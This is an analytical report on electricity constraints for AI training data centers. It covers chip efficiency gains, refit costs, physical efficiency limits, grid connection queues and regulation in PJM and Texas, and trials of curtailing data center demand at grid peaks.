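So far, the other equipment in AI clusters seems to have kept up reasonably well with the chips. The performance per watt of leading clusters has grown by about 34 percent a year, not far below the rate for leading chips. Better chips account for almost all of that growth. Designers can connect more GPUs to each network link or general-purpose processor, so the overhead per operation can fall.

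Better cooling and power delivery can help, but not for long. A site that cut its PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 could run 17 percent more computing hardware on the same power. Eliminating all cooling and electrical losses would allow 40 percent more, the same as one year of chip progress at the leading rate. The largest cloud companies have less to gain because their PUE has leveled off at around 1.1, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025). That figure covers their data centers generally, whereas the estimates for AI sites use PUE at peak load.

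### Growth with a fixed power supply

A developer limited to 1 GW of power could still increase its training compute by installing more efficient chips. If chip efficiency improved 40 percent a year and the developer always had the newest chips, a tenfold increase in training compute would take 6.8 years. Training compute for frontier models has historically grown about 4.5 times a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes 1.5 years. If the efficiency of the developer's installed chips improved by only 26 percent a year, the tenfold increase would take ten years.

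After five years, compute at the fixed-power site would have grown about fivefold, compared with more than 1,800-fold at the historical rate. Lengthening each run by 15 percent a year would cut the time needed for a tenfold increase to a little under five years. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic would have about the same effect if it doubled the speed, but the developer could do that only once.

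If the power supply were frozen, training compute would therefore still grow by about 40 percent a year, down from 350 percent, before counting any gains from algorithmic efficiency.

### What a refit costs

A developer gets the 40 percent improvement only if it replaces its chips. At 1,500 watts per chip, 1 GW powers about 670,000 H100s, which would cost $23 billion at the release price of $34,000 each. xAI's first Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion for 300 MW, which is also about $23 billion per gigawatt.

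Later chips should cost about as much per gigawatt as earlier ones. Epoch AI finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still buys roughly the same number of watts. A refit is cheaper than a new site because it reuses the building and the grid connection. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database*, a second-hand summary, puts the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion for 1.1 GW, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. If those figures are right, chips make up most of a site's cost, and a refit saves less than a third of the cost of a new site. Newer chips may also need different cooling, which would reduce the saving.

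Developers would not refit a site every year. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it has been 3.9 years. If a site were refitted every four years, each refit would multiply its computing capacity by 3.8 and cost about $23 billion, or nearly $6 billion a year. Electricity for the whole site would cost less than $0.9 billion a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Refitting therefore makes little sense as a way to save on electricity, but it may be worthwhile as a way to get more computing from a scarce grid connection.

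A refit also means switching off chips that still work. If the developer could build a second gigawatt site instead, it would have both the new chips and the old ones. The refitted site would have about a fifth less computing capacity than the two sites together if the old chips were four years old, and 42 percent less if they were one year old. A developer with recent chips therefore has a strong reason to look for more power before replacing them.

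Dan Alistarh, a computer scientist at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, told Quartz that energy bills roughly double when customers upgrade to newer Nvidia chips. A site already using all its power would have to replace its chips with fewer new ones, perhaps 370,000 GB200 GPUs in place of 670,000 H100s.

### New Carlisle and Colossus 2

The largest operating sites show how much the choice of chip matters. In early November 2026 New Carlisle had the most power and Colossus 2 the most computing capacity. Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 has since risen to 1,246 MW of IT power, which puts it first on both measures. Dividing power by capacity gives the watts each site needs for one H100-equivalent:

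| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Watts of IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 878 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 827 |

New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, while the owners of Colossus 2, Prometheus and Fairwater rely mainly on Nvidia's. Colossus 2 has 1.5 times as much computing capacity per watt of IT power as New Carlisle, which only about matches a standard H100 server at 1,275 watts per chip.

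Cooling probably narrows the difference. With the default PUEs of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for Colossus 2, Colossus 2's 50 percent advantage falls to about 30 percent per watt of facility power, though the sites' real PUEs may differ. The four sites other than New Carlisle have very similar figures, but this could be because Epoch AI often calculates power from the number and type of chips.

Amazon had reasons other than energy to use Trainium. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* reports that Amazon claims about 30 percent better price performance for Trainium2 than for comparable GPUs. If power had been by far the scarcest input at New Carlisle, Amazon would have had a strong reason to use more energy-efficient chips there. Its choice of Trainium suggests that the price or supply of chips mattered at least as much as power.

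### How far efficiency can go

Ho and colleagues estimate how much better CMOS processors, the kind in nearly all computers, could become. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Switches and wires are counted per operation. The estimate of energy per switch starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit at a given temperature. Storing the bit reliably takes perhaps ten to a hundred times more energy. Every quantity has a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and the calculation uses random combinations of values from these ranges. Leakage current is too small to matter in most cases.

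"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for the limit at 4-bit precision. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, this equals 2.9 × 10^14 at 16-bit precision, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The paper gives a 50 percent chance that progress stops before reaching that level, and a range of 50 to 1,000 times for the improvement still possible. If efficiency grows 40 percent a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach 50 times its efficiency around 2034 and 200 times around 2038, so physical limits are unlikely to end the trend before 2030.

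Engineering constraints could slow efficiency gains much sooner. Much of the estimated room for improvement depends on lowering voltage. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy for charging wires by a factor of 49, but voltages have almost stopped falling. The 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that by 2037 voltage will be 0.6 volts, capacitance per unit length will not have fallen, and transistor spacing will have shrunk only from 48 to 38 nanometers. If wire length shrinks in proportion to spacing, charging each wire will take about 40 percent less energy. That is less than two years' progress at the recent rate, so most of the gains would have to come from designs that use fewer wires and switches per operation.

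The model also treats the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as representative. Real training needs a great deal of data from memory, so actual systems would probably fall short of the limit. But the conversion to 16 bits may overstate the energy needed. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the limit would be more than 800 times the H100's efficiency.

This analysis does not apply to analog computing, to chips that compute inside their memory, or to reversible circuits, which would recover energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* identifies one opportunity in analog circuits that multiply and add with far fewer transistors. Such designs could exceed the model's limits, but developers would first have to make them work for training at scale.

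### Whether efficiency raises demand

More efficient chips could lead companies to use more electricity. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased coal consumption, because they made coal useful for more purposes. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* applies this argument, known as the rebound effect, to AI. The argument requires elastic demand, meaning that buyers want much more computation when its cost falls.

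AI's electricity use has risen despite better chips. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* reports that US servers for AI used 2 terawatt-hours in 2017 and 40 in 2023. Over those six years, efficiency gains of 40 percent a year would have cut the energy per operation by a factor of 7.5. These figures do not show that efficiency caused the increase in electricity use, since companies also found that larger models were worth more.

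Efficiency can still slow the growth of energy use, as it has across data centers as a whole. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that their workloads grew by 340 percent while their energy use grew by only 20 to 70 percent. Energy per workload therefore fell by more than 60 percent, but demand grew enough to raise total energy use anyway. AI companies will find this hard to repeat. Mytton points out that much of the past improvement came from moving work out of inefficient company server rooms into modern cloud data centers, which the main AI developers already use.

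Electricity is also too small a part of the cost of computation for energy savings alone to raise demand much. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. A 40 percent gain in efficiency, with no other change, would lower the total by less than 3 percent. The falling price of computation is a much stronger incentive to use more of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. New chips bring both improvements at once, so the effect of energy efficiency is hard to isolate.

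A developer with a fixed power supply uses every gain in chip efficiency to do more training. The gains therefore loosen the power limit on training but don't reduce power use or emissions. Across the industry, power demand rises and falls with spending on chips, because a dollar's worth of chips still needs about as much power as before. Better chips reduce the power needed to train a given model, but total demand will keep rising as long as companies add chips faster than they retire them.

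## Connecting a gigawatt site to the grid

Most companies that keep adding chips want a grid connection, even for sites that first run on their own generators. In its essay on decentralized training, Epoch AI puts the wait for connection requests above 200 MW at more than 55 months.

It is unclear what this figure measures. Epoch AI was writing about large loads such as data centers, but "interconnection request" is also the usual term for a power plant's application to join the grid. The essay doesn't identify which grids or years the figure covers. If the figure comes from records of power plants, it is poor evidence about data centers. It also can't be typical of the largest AI sites, since several of them opened in under two years, some on their own generators. At the other extreme, CSIS reports seven-year waits in Northern Virginia.

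### Two separate queues

Data centers and power plants wait in separate queues to connect to the grid, one for loads and one for generators. Engineers study whether the grid can bring each load enough power and carry away each generator's output. News reports often confuse the two queues, which is easy to do in Texas because both are very large. In January 2025 the generator queue at ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, held 384 GW, made up of 165 GW of storage, 153 GW of solar, 38 GW of wind and 28 GW of gas. CSIS expects that many of these projects will never be finished.

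The ERCOT queue for large loads reached 474 GW by November 2026, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. This is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand of just over 90 GW.

Texas connects power plants quickly under a policy called "connect and manage". A plant can join before the utility has strengthened the wider network, and ERCOT orders it to produce less when the lines are full. A data center meant to run day and night can't accept similar cuts to its power supply, so short waits for power plants don't imply short waits for data centers.

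PJM covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. Its 2025 forecast has peak demand rising by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of the increase, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). PJM (2026) projects that its studies of both new power plants and large loads will take two years, not including construction.

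### One request from application to energization

A developer that wants 1 GW for a training site in PJM's territory usually applies to the local utility, because a data center is a retail customer and the states regulate retail service. The application states where the site is, how much power it will need and when. Filing is quick, but the request may then wait behind others.

For the load study, engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line or transformer would overload and whether voltages would stay within limits, both in normal operation and after a line or power plant fails. PJM's current process includes three complete system impact studies. Some of this repetition is hard to avoid because each study assumes that certain other projects will go ahead, and when one withdraws, the results for nearby projects can change.

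The engineers also need to know how the site will respond to a disturbance on the grid. Data centers protect their computers by switching to backup power, and if many switch at once, the sudden drop in demand can destabilize the grid. After an incident on July 22, 2026, PJM proposed rules on which disturbances a data center must stay connected through.

The study produces a list of network upgrades, such as a new substation, larger transformers or a new transmission line. Completing these upgrades is probably the slowest step for a gigawatt site. Northern Virginia is in PJM's territory, so if PJM's studies take two years, other steps must account for up to five years of the longest waits there. A new line needs a route, agreements with landowners and permits before construction can start.

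Larger sites are more likely to need long-distance transmission lines. In 2024 John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility NextEra, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work", according to Epoch AI. Even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Microsoft's Fairwater campus, at about 2.7 GW of facility power, would use around 40 percent of the capacity of one such corridor. A 10 GW site would need more than the full capacity of one corridor, plus a margin to keep running if a line failed. China, India and the European Union have direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 GW. A developer can reduce the need for long-distance transmission by building near large power plants, but few places have several gigawatts to spare.

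The developer, the utility and the regulators then have to settle who pays for the upgrades. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has proposed that all customers in the region share upgrade costs up to $500,000 per megawatt of new load or $25 million, whichever is less. The new customer would pay the rest over as long as 40 years. The $25 million limit applies to any site above 50 MW, so if the upgrades for a gigawatt site cost $500 million, the developer would pay $475 million. That is about 1.5 percent of the roughly $32 billion that a gigawatt site costs, so a developer would presumably pay it to open even a few months sooner.

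The contract has to protect the utility if the data center never opens or closes early. Epoch AI says utilities worry about a fall in AI demand or the bankruptcy of a newer company such as OpenAI, and thinks this is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build their data centers. Utilities ask for deposits and financial guarantees, and often for a minimum bill, which the customer pays even if it uses less power. With an 80 percent minimum, a 1 GW site drawing 500 MW would still pay for 800 MW. New standards in Texas require long-term minimum bills, considerable financial security and a non-refundable contribution to construction, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

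Missing equipment can delay a site even after all parties have signed the contract. The site needs transformers to lower the voltage of the transmission line, and switchgear, which includes the circuit breakers that isolate a fault. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order. A utility that waits for the final study before ordering adds the delivery time to the schedule, while one that orders early may end up with the wrong equipment if the plan changes.

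At energization, the utility tests the equipment and switches on the supply, often in stages as the developer finishes each building. Some sites can connect before the grid upgrades are complete if they agree to use less power when the grid is short of capacity.

### Requests that will never become data centers

A developer with one project has good reason to file several requests, because it doesn't know which utility will offer power first and, until recently, an application cost little compared with the value of an early connection. Five requests for one 1 GW project add 5 GW to the queues. Other developers apply without a customer or financing, hoping to sell the site once it has power.

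The ERCOT queue contains many such requests. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June 2026 that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Epoch AI assumes 100 GW for all US AI data centers in 2030, which is about a fifth of the Texas queue. CSIS cites a forecast that Texas and Virginia together will have 34 percent of US data center capacity that year. If that share also held for AI, the two states would have 34 GW. Even if all of it were in Texas, it would be about 7 percent of what companies have requested there. This comparison is rough because the queue also includes other industries and projects planned for after 2030.

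Utilities in PJM have already lowered their demand forecasts. PJM's July 2026 capacity auction, in which power plants commit to being available in a future year, fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed (*FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, The National Law Review, 2026). PJM planned a special purchase to fill the gap. In November, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported an estimate by Jefferies analysts that PJM might need to buy only 630 MW, because utilities now expected less demand from large loads. The shortfall is the difference between the capacity PJM needed and the capacity it secured, both much larger numbers, so lowering expected demand by about 6 GW, a fifth of the growth PJM had forecast from data centers, would remove most of it.

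Speculative requests also delay serious developers, since engineers may spend months studying projects that nobody will build and designing upgrades for them. Regulators have responded by making requests more expensive and asking for more proof that projects are serious. Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and show that they control their site. PJM proposes to test applicants' readiness and finances earlier. Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Energy Department wants PJM to track which projects open and which shrink, stall or disappear, so that customers pay for the power plants built to serve them.

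These measures should deter speculators more than they deter frontier developers. A company about to spend tens of billions of dollars on chips can post a large deposit, but a young company may need a wealthier partner to guarantee its contract.

### Federal rules since October 2025

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider rules for connecting loads above 20 MW, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). In December FERC ruled on a related dispute about data centers built beside power plants in PJM. It referred to "significant delays" in connecting power plants and loads, and ordered PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*.

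On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. ERCOT is not among them, because its grid lies within Texas and is largely outside FERC's authority. FERC asked for faster studies, new services for flexible loads and rules that protect other customers from paying for upgrades. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026).

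Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the proposals that the operators have since filed. Most include upfront deposits, cost-recovery contracts and some form of flexible service, but they differ enough that a developer will have to learn each region's rules. New York's operator would create new procedures for loads of 50 MW or more. MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, proposes standard cost-recovery agreements and a public dashboard. California's operator would leave local utilities in charge. New England's would charge an exit fee and require customers who want firm service to bring new power supply.

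FERC could object to New England's requirement that large loads bring new capacity. PJM planned a similar requirement and would have curtailed large loads without matching generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9 because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

PJM filed its latest proposal on November 16. Under the proposal, PJM would study power plants and large loads together and finish in 12 months instead of two years. An initial screening would give developers early results, so those facing expensive upgrades could withdraw before the single full study. PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, but it doesn't expect to open the first application window until late November 2027. Even if everything goes to plan, the first studies would finish around the end of 2028, too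 late to help the multi-gigawatt sites due that year.

Some of the companies that want faster connections oppose the plan. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM in October that combining the studies could lengthen delays, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, makes a similar argument on behalf of corporate energy buyers. Both groups' members may also have to pay more of the grid's costs under the proposal, which gives them another reason to object. Still, their concern about delays is plausible because a combined study includes more projects, any of which could withdraw.

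PJM says that neither power plants nor transmission lines are coming online fast enough, and that it can influence only how quickly it studies them. If the study took a year less, a site with a seven-year wait would still wait six years.

### The Texas pause

Texas had a reputation as one of the easiest states to build a data center in. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking to connect to the ERCOT grid and paused connections in "Batch Zero", the first group of large loads that ERCOT planned to study together. About 300 large data centers could be delayed, but the order did not cover many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

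On September 21 Abbott extended the pause to permits from the state's environmental agency. This made the halt harder to avoid, because a data center with its own gas generators still needs an air permit. Kern cites a report by two advocacy groups that the agency still mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects within days of the order. Abbott's office said it had approved no permits. The agency later said it had suspended the permits that its automated system had let through.

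The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, about eight weeks after the September order and before the audit was complete. It apparently issued its first new permit to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that ERCOT had received answers from 93 percent of 465 projects and planned to report its findings on December 10, with a commission meeting on December 17. The agency's announcement concerned permits. Abbott had separately paused grid connections until the audit was finished.

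The pause may also return. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised to keep data center approvals paused until lawmakers pass new rules. The legislature's regular session runs until the end of May. If grid connections stayed on hold until then, the affected projects would lose about ten months for reasons unrelated to engineering.

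Sites that already had connections could continue. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate site in Abilene by September 10, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, while both halts were in force. The pause therefore threatens the training clusters planned for 2028 and later more than those now operating.

### Household bills and local opposition

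Rising electricity bills have given opponents of data centers an issue that appeals to both parties, but the evidence that data centers are responsible is mixed. When a data center arrives, a utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, which lowers everyone's rates. If the utility has to build new lines and power plants, rates may rise unless the data center pays for them. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that found lower average retail prices in states where demand had grown. Prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centers, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

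PJM's wholesale market may be an exception. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centers. Some observers blame PJM's demand forecasts more than the data centers' actual consumption. Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices. If these observers are right, speculative requests may be raising household bills as well as slowing the queue.

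Disputes over who pays have already caused delays. In September FERC suspended PJM's special capacity purchase for five months, mainly because PJM had not justified how it would divide the cost among local utilities. Monterose (2026) reported in *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns* that consumer advocates asked FERC on November 30 to stop PJM's December capacity auction because data centers could raise bills. Postponing the auction might protect customers for a while, but investors would wait longer to learn what PJM will pay for new capacity.

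Residents near proposed sites also object to noise, water use and pollution from gas generators. Local benefits can be smaller than developers suggest. Oracle representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs in Abilene, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100, according to Kern. The city expects about $30 million a year from the project even after a tax reduction, and its sales tax revenue was up 34 percent through May, but rents have risen by nearly half. Developers can address some complaints with quieter equipment or payments to the town, and they can build training clusters in places that want them. But a second site requires another grid application, which gives developers one more reason to file several at once.

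## Using spare grid capacity by cutting demand at peaks

A gigawatt site can wait years for a grid connection, partly because engineers plan for it to draw full power even when the grid is most strained. A data center that agrees to draw less at those times may be able to connect before the utility finishes its upgrades.

Utilities build enough plants and lines for the highest demand they expect, usually on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning. Demand is far lower most of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) examined 22 grid areas that serve 95 percent of US peak demand and found that average demand was between 43 and 61 percent of the peak, depending on the area. A new load that cuts its demand at the peak could use some of the equipment that is idle the rest of the year.

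### The Duke estimate

Norris and colleagues took each area's hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and treated the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the area could serve. They then added a new load of constant size and counted any demand above the limit as curtailed:

curtailment rate = energy above the limit in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

For each area, they searched for the new load at which this rate, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen value.

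| Curtailment rate | New US load (GW) | Of which PJM (GW) | Of which ERCOT (GW) | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25% | 76 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 17.8 | 10.0 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 23.6 | 14.7 | 366 | 2.5 |

Cutting a site's annual energy use by 0.25 percent is equivalent to shutting it down completely for 22 hours. Most cuts are partial, though. For example, if an area can serve 100 GW, its existing customers want 93 GW and its new data centers want 10 GW, the data centers have to give up only 3 GW. Because of partial cuts like this, the lost energy is spread over about 85 hours, with an average cut of 26 percent. The new load keeps at least half its power in all but 12 of those hours.

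### How much of the 76 GW is usable

Norris and colleagues caution that their figures are not an accurate estimate of how much load the grid could add, mainly because they did not model transmission. A gigawatt site can overload a nearby line even when the region is well below its peak. Such a site also needs its own substation, no matter how flexible its demand is, and Norris and colleagues cite waits of two to five years for transformers in 2024.

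Each area in the study has its own limit, but an area may have met its past peaks partly with imports from its neighbors. Heat waves and other bad weather often cover several regions at once, and if data centers were using the spare capacity in all of them, neighbors would have less power to send. A site could also lose far more power in the worst years than the nine-year average of 22 hours' worth.

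The study probably overstates spare capacity in spring and fall because it applies the summer limit to April, May, September and October, when power plants close for maintenance. In October 2026, unusually warm weather during planned outages led PJM to issue an alert and recall plants from maintenance, as T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports. A PJM official told a federal conference the same month that data centers' near-constant demand makes these seasons harder to manage, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026).

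Many sites would also be using the same spare capacity, and each addition makes cuts more frequent for the next. Raising the added demand from 76 to 126 GW increases the average curtailment rate from 0.25 to 1 percent. If sites making up the first 76 GW had contracts that held their cuts at 0.25 percent, those making up the next 50 GW would have to give up about 2.1 percent of their energy.

Some of the study's assumptions are too cautious. Norris and colleagues left out the reserves that grid operators keep above the highest demand they have seen. But PJM can't count on large reserves, given the shortfall in its July capacity auction. Its 13.3 GW of headroom is also less than half the growth it expects from data centers by 2030, and its board projects about 70 GW of new large loads by 2038, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

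Epoch AI expects flexible demand to free up tens of gigawatts but worries that nobody has tried it at close to 100 GW. Even if only a quarter of the 76 GW proved usable, those 19 GW would exceed the highest forecast for a single training run in 2030. That capacity would be spread across the country, so it would help a group of linked sites more than one very large campus.

### What a cut does to a training run

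The mildest way to save power is to lower the chips' clock speed. Slower chips can run at a lower voltage, so at first their power falls faster than their speed. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix in which researchers limited the power of Nvidia A100 chips, which normally draw up to 400 watts. Small reductions slowed the work only modestly, but the slowdown grew as the limit fell. At intermediate limits, pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, slowed more than fine-tuning (later adjustment of a trained model) or inference did.

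In a large training run, the operator has to slow all the GPUs together, because faster ones would have to wait for slower ones. GPU power must also fall by a larger percentage than the site's total, because GPUs draw only about 41 percent of facility power. If the other computing equipment kept drawing the same power and cooling power fell in proportion to the heat, cutting the site's power by 26 percent would require cutting GPU power by 45 percent.

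For a deeper cut, the operator can pause the run. The system first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and everything else needed to continue. The chips then drop to low power. When the cut ends, they load the checkpoint and resume. Developers already do this regularly, because chip failures can force an entire run to stop, as Epoch AI points out. The operator can also continue with fewer chips, which likewise requires saving a checkpoint and redividing the work among them.

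These cuts would delay training only slightly. At the 0.25 percent rate, a developer would face about 50 cuts a year, averaging 1.7 hours each and totaling 85 hours. If it stopped the whole run every time, even when a partial slowdown would do, and lost another half hour to each restart, it would lose about 110 hours a year, or 1.3 percent. A 100-day run that fell in the worst season and included all 50 cuts would take less than five days longer. If the developer instead slowed the chips only as much as each cut required, and speed fell in proportion to power, the run would lose about 22 hours.

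Developers would not cut demand at peaks merely to save on electricity, because the idle chip time would cost more than the electricity saved. Chips for a gigawatt site cost about $23 billion, or roughly $660,000 an hour over four years, while an hour's electricity costs $100,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Stopping for 110 hours a year would waste about $72 million of chip time annually. But if the chips would otherwise be waiting for a connection, opening one month earlier would gain about $480 million of chip time, enough to offset more than six years of such stops.

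Bitcoin miners have a stronger incentive to cut demand at peaks because their hardware earns less than AI hardware. Norris and colleagues cite a mining company in Texas that at times cut its demand by 95 percent, and in one month earned more from doing so than from mining.

Batteries or generators let a site draw less from the grid without slowing the chips. A 1 GW site would need about 440 MWh of storage to cover an average cut of 260 MW for 1.7 hours, and 2,000 MWh to cover a half-power cut for four hours. Generators can run longer than batteries, but pollution rules often limit the use of diesel backup units. The Energy Department estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, according to T&D World.

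### Rapid power swings

Training can also make a whole site's power demand rise and fall every few seconds, which is a problem at any hour. In each training step, thousands of chips together calculate at close to full power and then draw less while they exchange results.

The GPUs at a 1 GW site draw about 410 MW. If they fell to half power during each exchange, the site's demand would swing by about 200 MW. British demand surges by a similar amount, 200 to 400 MW according to Epoch AI, when television viewers boil water during commercial breaks. Grid operators can prepare for that surge because they know the broadcast schedule. But power plants can't adjust their output every few seconds to follow a training run, and repeated swings can strain generators or set off wider oscillations on the grid. A crash that stops every chip at once causes a larger drop.

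Operators can smooth the swings with batteries or capacitors near the servers, or by limiting how quickly the chips change their power draw. They can also run meaningless calculations on waiting chips to keep power steady, but this wastes electricity. The swings remain a problem even when the grid has spare capacity, and a badly managed curtailment can add to it. Norris and colleagues warn that reducing a large load too quickly could destabilize the local voltage. In the Phoenix trial, the utilities required the cluster to reduce and restore its power gradually over 15 minutes.

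### Trials and contracts

The Phoenix trial, held in May 2025 on 256 A100s in an Oracle data center, tested software from Emerald AI, a startup that sells systems for making data centers' power use flexible. During peak demand on two days, the cluster cut its power by 25 percent for three hours. The researchers had consulted industry partners and set a maximum slowdown for each job, ranging from zero to 50 percent. Every job stayed within its limit in all 33 experiments. However, Colangelo and colleagues measured the power of the GPUs, not of the whole facility. Under the power breakdown used above, a 25 percent cut in GPU power would reduce a site's total by only about 14 percent if cooling were the only other load to fall.

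A later trial in London used 96 newer Nvidia chips that together drew 130 kilowatts. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster met more than 200 power targets over five days, some of them set without warning. It cut its power use by about 30 percent within 40 seconds in a simulated emergency, and in other tests it held cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed less important ones.

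That result is hard to apply to a frontier training run. A gigawatt site is about 7,700 times the size of the London cluster, and if one run occupies all of it, there are no lower-priority jobs to delay. A developer could protect its main run by pausing experiments elsewhere on the same grid, since experiments and other research account for most of its development compute. That would help with a regional shortage but not with an overloaded line next to the training site. Most of the people who ran both trials worked for Emerald AI, though utilities and EPRI took part.

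EPRI started its DCFlex project in October 2024 to test data center flexibility with technology companies, utilities and grid operators. The project supported the Phoenix trial and helped arrange a test that moved 10 percent of an inference service's live traffic from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak. Moving users' requests this way is much easier than moving a training run.

By March 2026, Nvidia and Emerald AI had run trials at five commercial data centers and planned a commercial-scale deployment in Virginia later that year, according to 魏's *輝達攜手Emerald AI等合作 重塑AI工廠電網結構*. In September, the two companies and Google formed an alliance to promote flexible data centers, which could bring "faster, larger connections", according to Parker's *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (2026).

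Google has gone beyond trials, reducing non-urgent computing during grid shortages in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan, according to Norris and colleagues. Epoch AI reports that Google has since agreed to make similar cuts in Indiana and Tennessee, but gives no figures for their size. The agreements therefore show that a large AI company will accept such terms, but not how much power they can free. In PJM's territory, Google is also paying for up to 100 MW, a tenth of what a gigawatt site needs, from small energy resources at homes and businesses. The company Voltus will combine these resources to offset data center demand under a three-year deal described in T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*.

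### Rules in Texas and PJM

Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires new sites of 75 MW or more, as a condition of connection, to install equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid is close to rolling blackouts. The law also calls for a voluntary program that pays large customers to reduce demand. Emergency disconnection protects households, but it doesn't necessarily shorten a developer's wait to connect, because engineers may still plan for the site's full demand. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has separately proposed treating loads that follow its instructions as flexible when it studies them, which could let them connect more megawatts.

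PJM's first plan, in 2025, would have exempted data centers from capacity charges if they agreed to have their power cut first. If too few volunteered, PJM would have made participation compulsory. Epoch AI reports that data center companies objected to receiving worse service than existing customers, while utilities argued that PJM had no authority to create what amounted to a new retail service. These objections were to compulsion and PJM's powers, not to flexible demand itself.

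The August 2026 version covered new loads of 50 MW or more that had not secured their own supply by June 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, PJM would have cut power to these loads before calling on the customers it already pays to reduce demand, and would have compensated the new loads at half the penalty rate for existing programs. PJM can't disconnect individual sites, so utilities and states would have had to make the cuts. WVTF's *The Mid-Atlantic's electric grid operator is taking steps* (2026) quotes Claire Lang-Ree of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, who welcomed the plan because, in her view, data centers were causing the shortfall and should pay for new supply.

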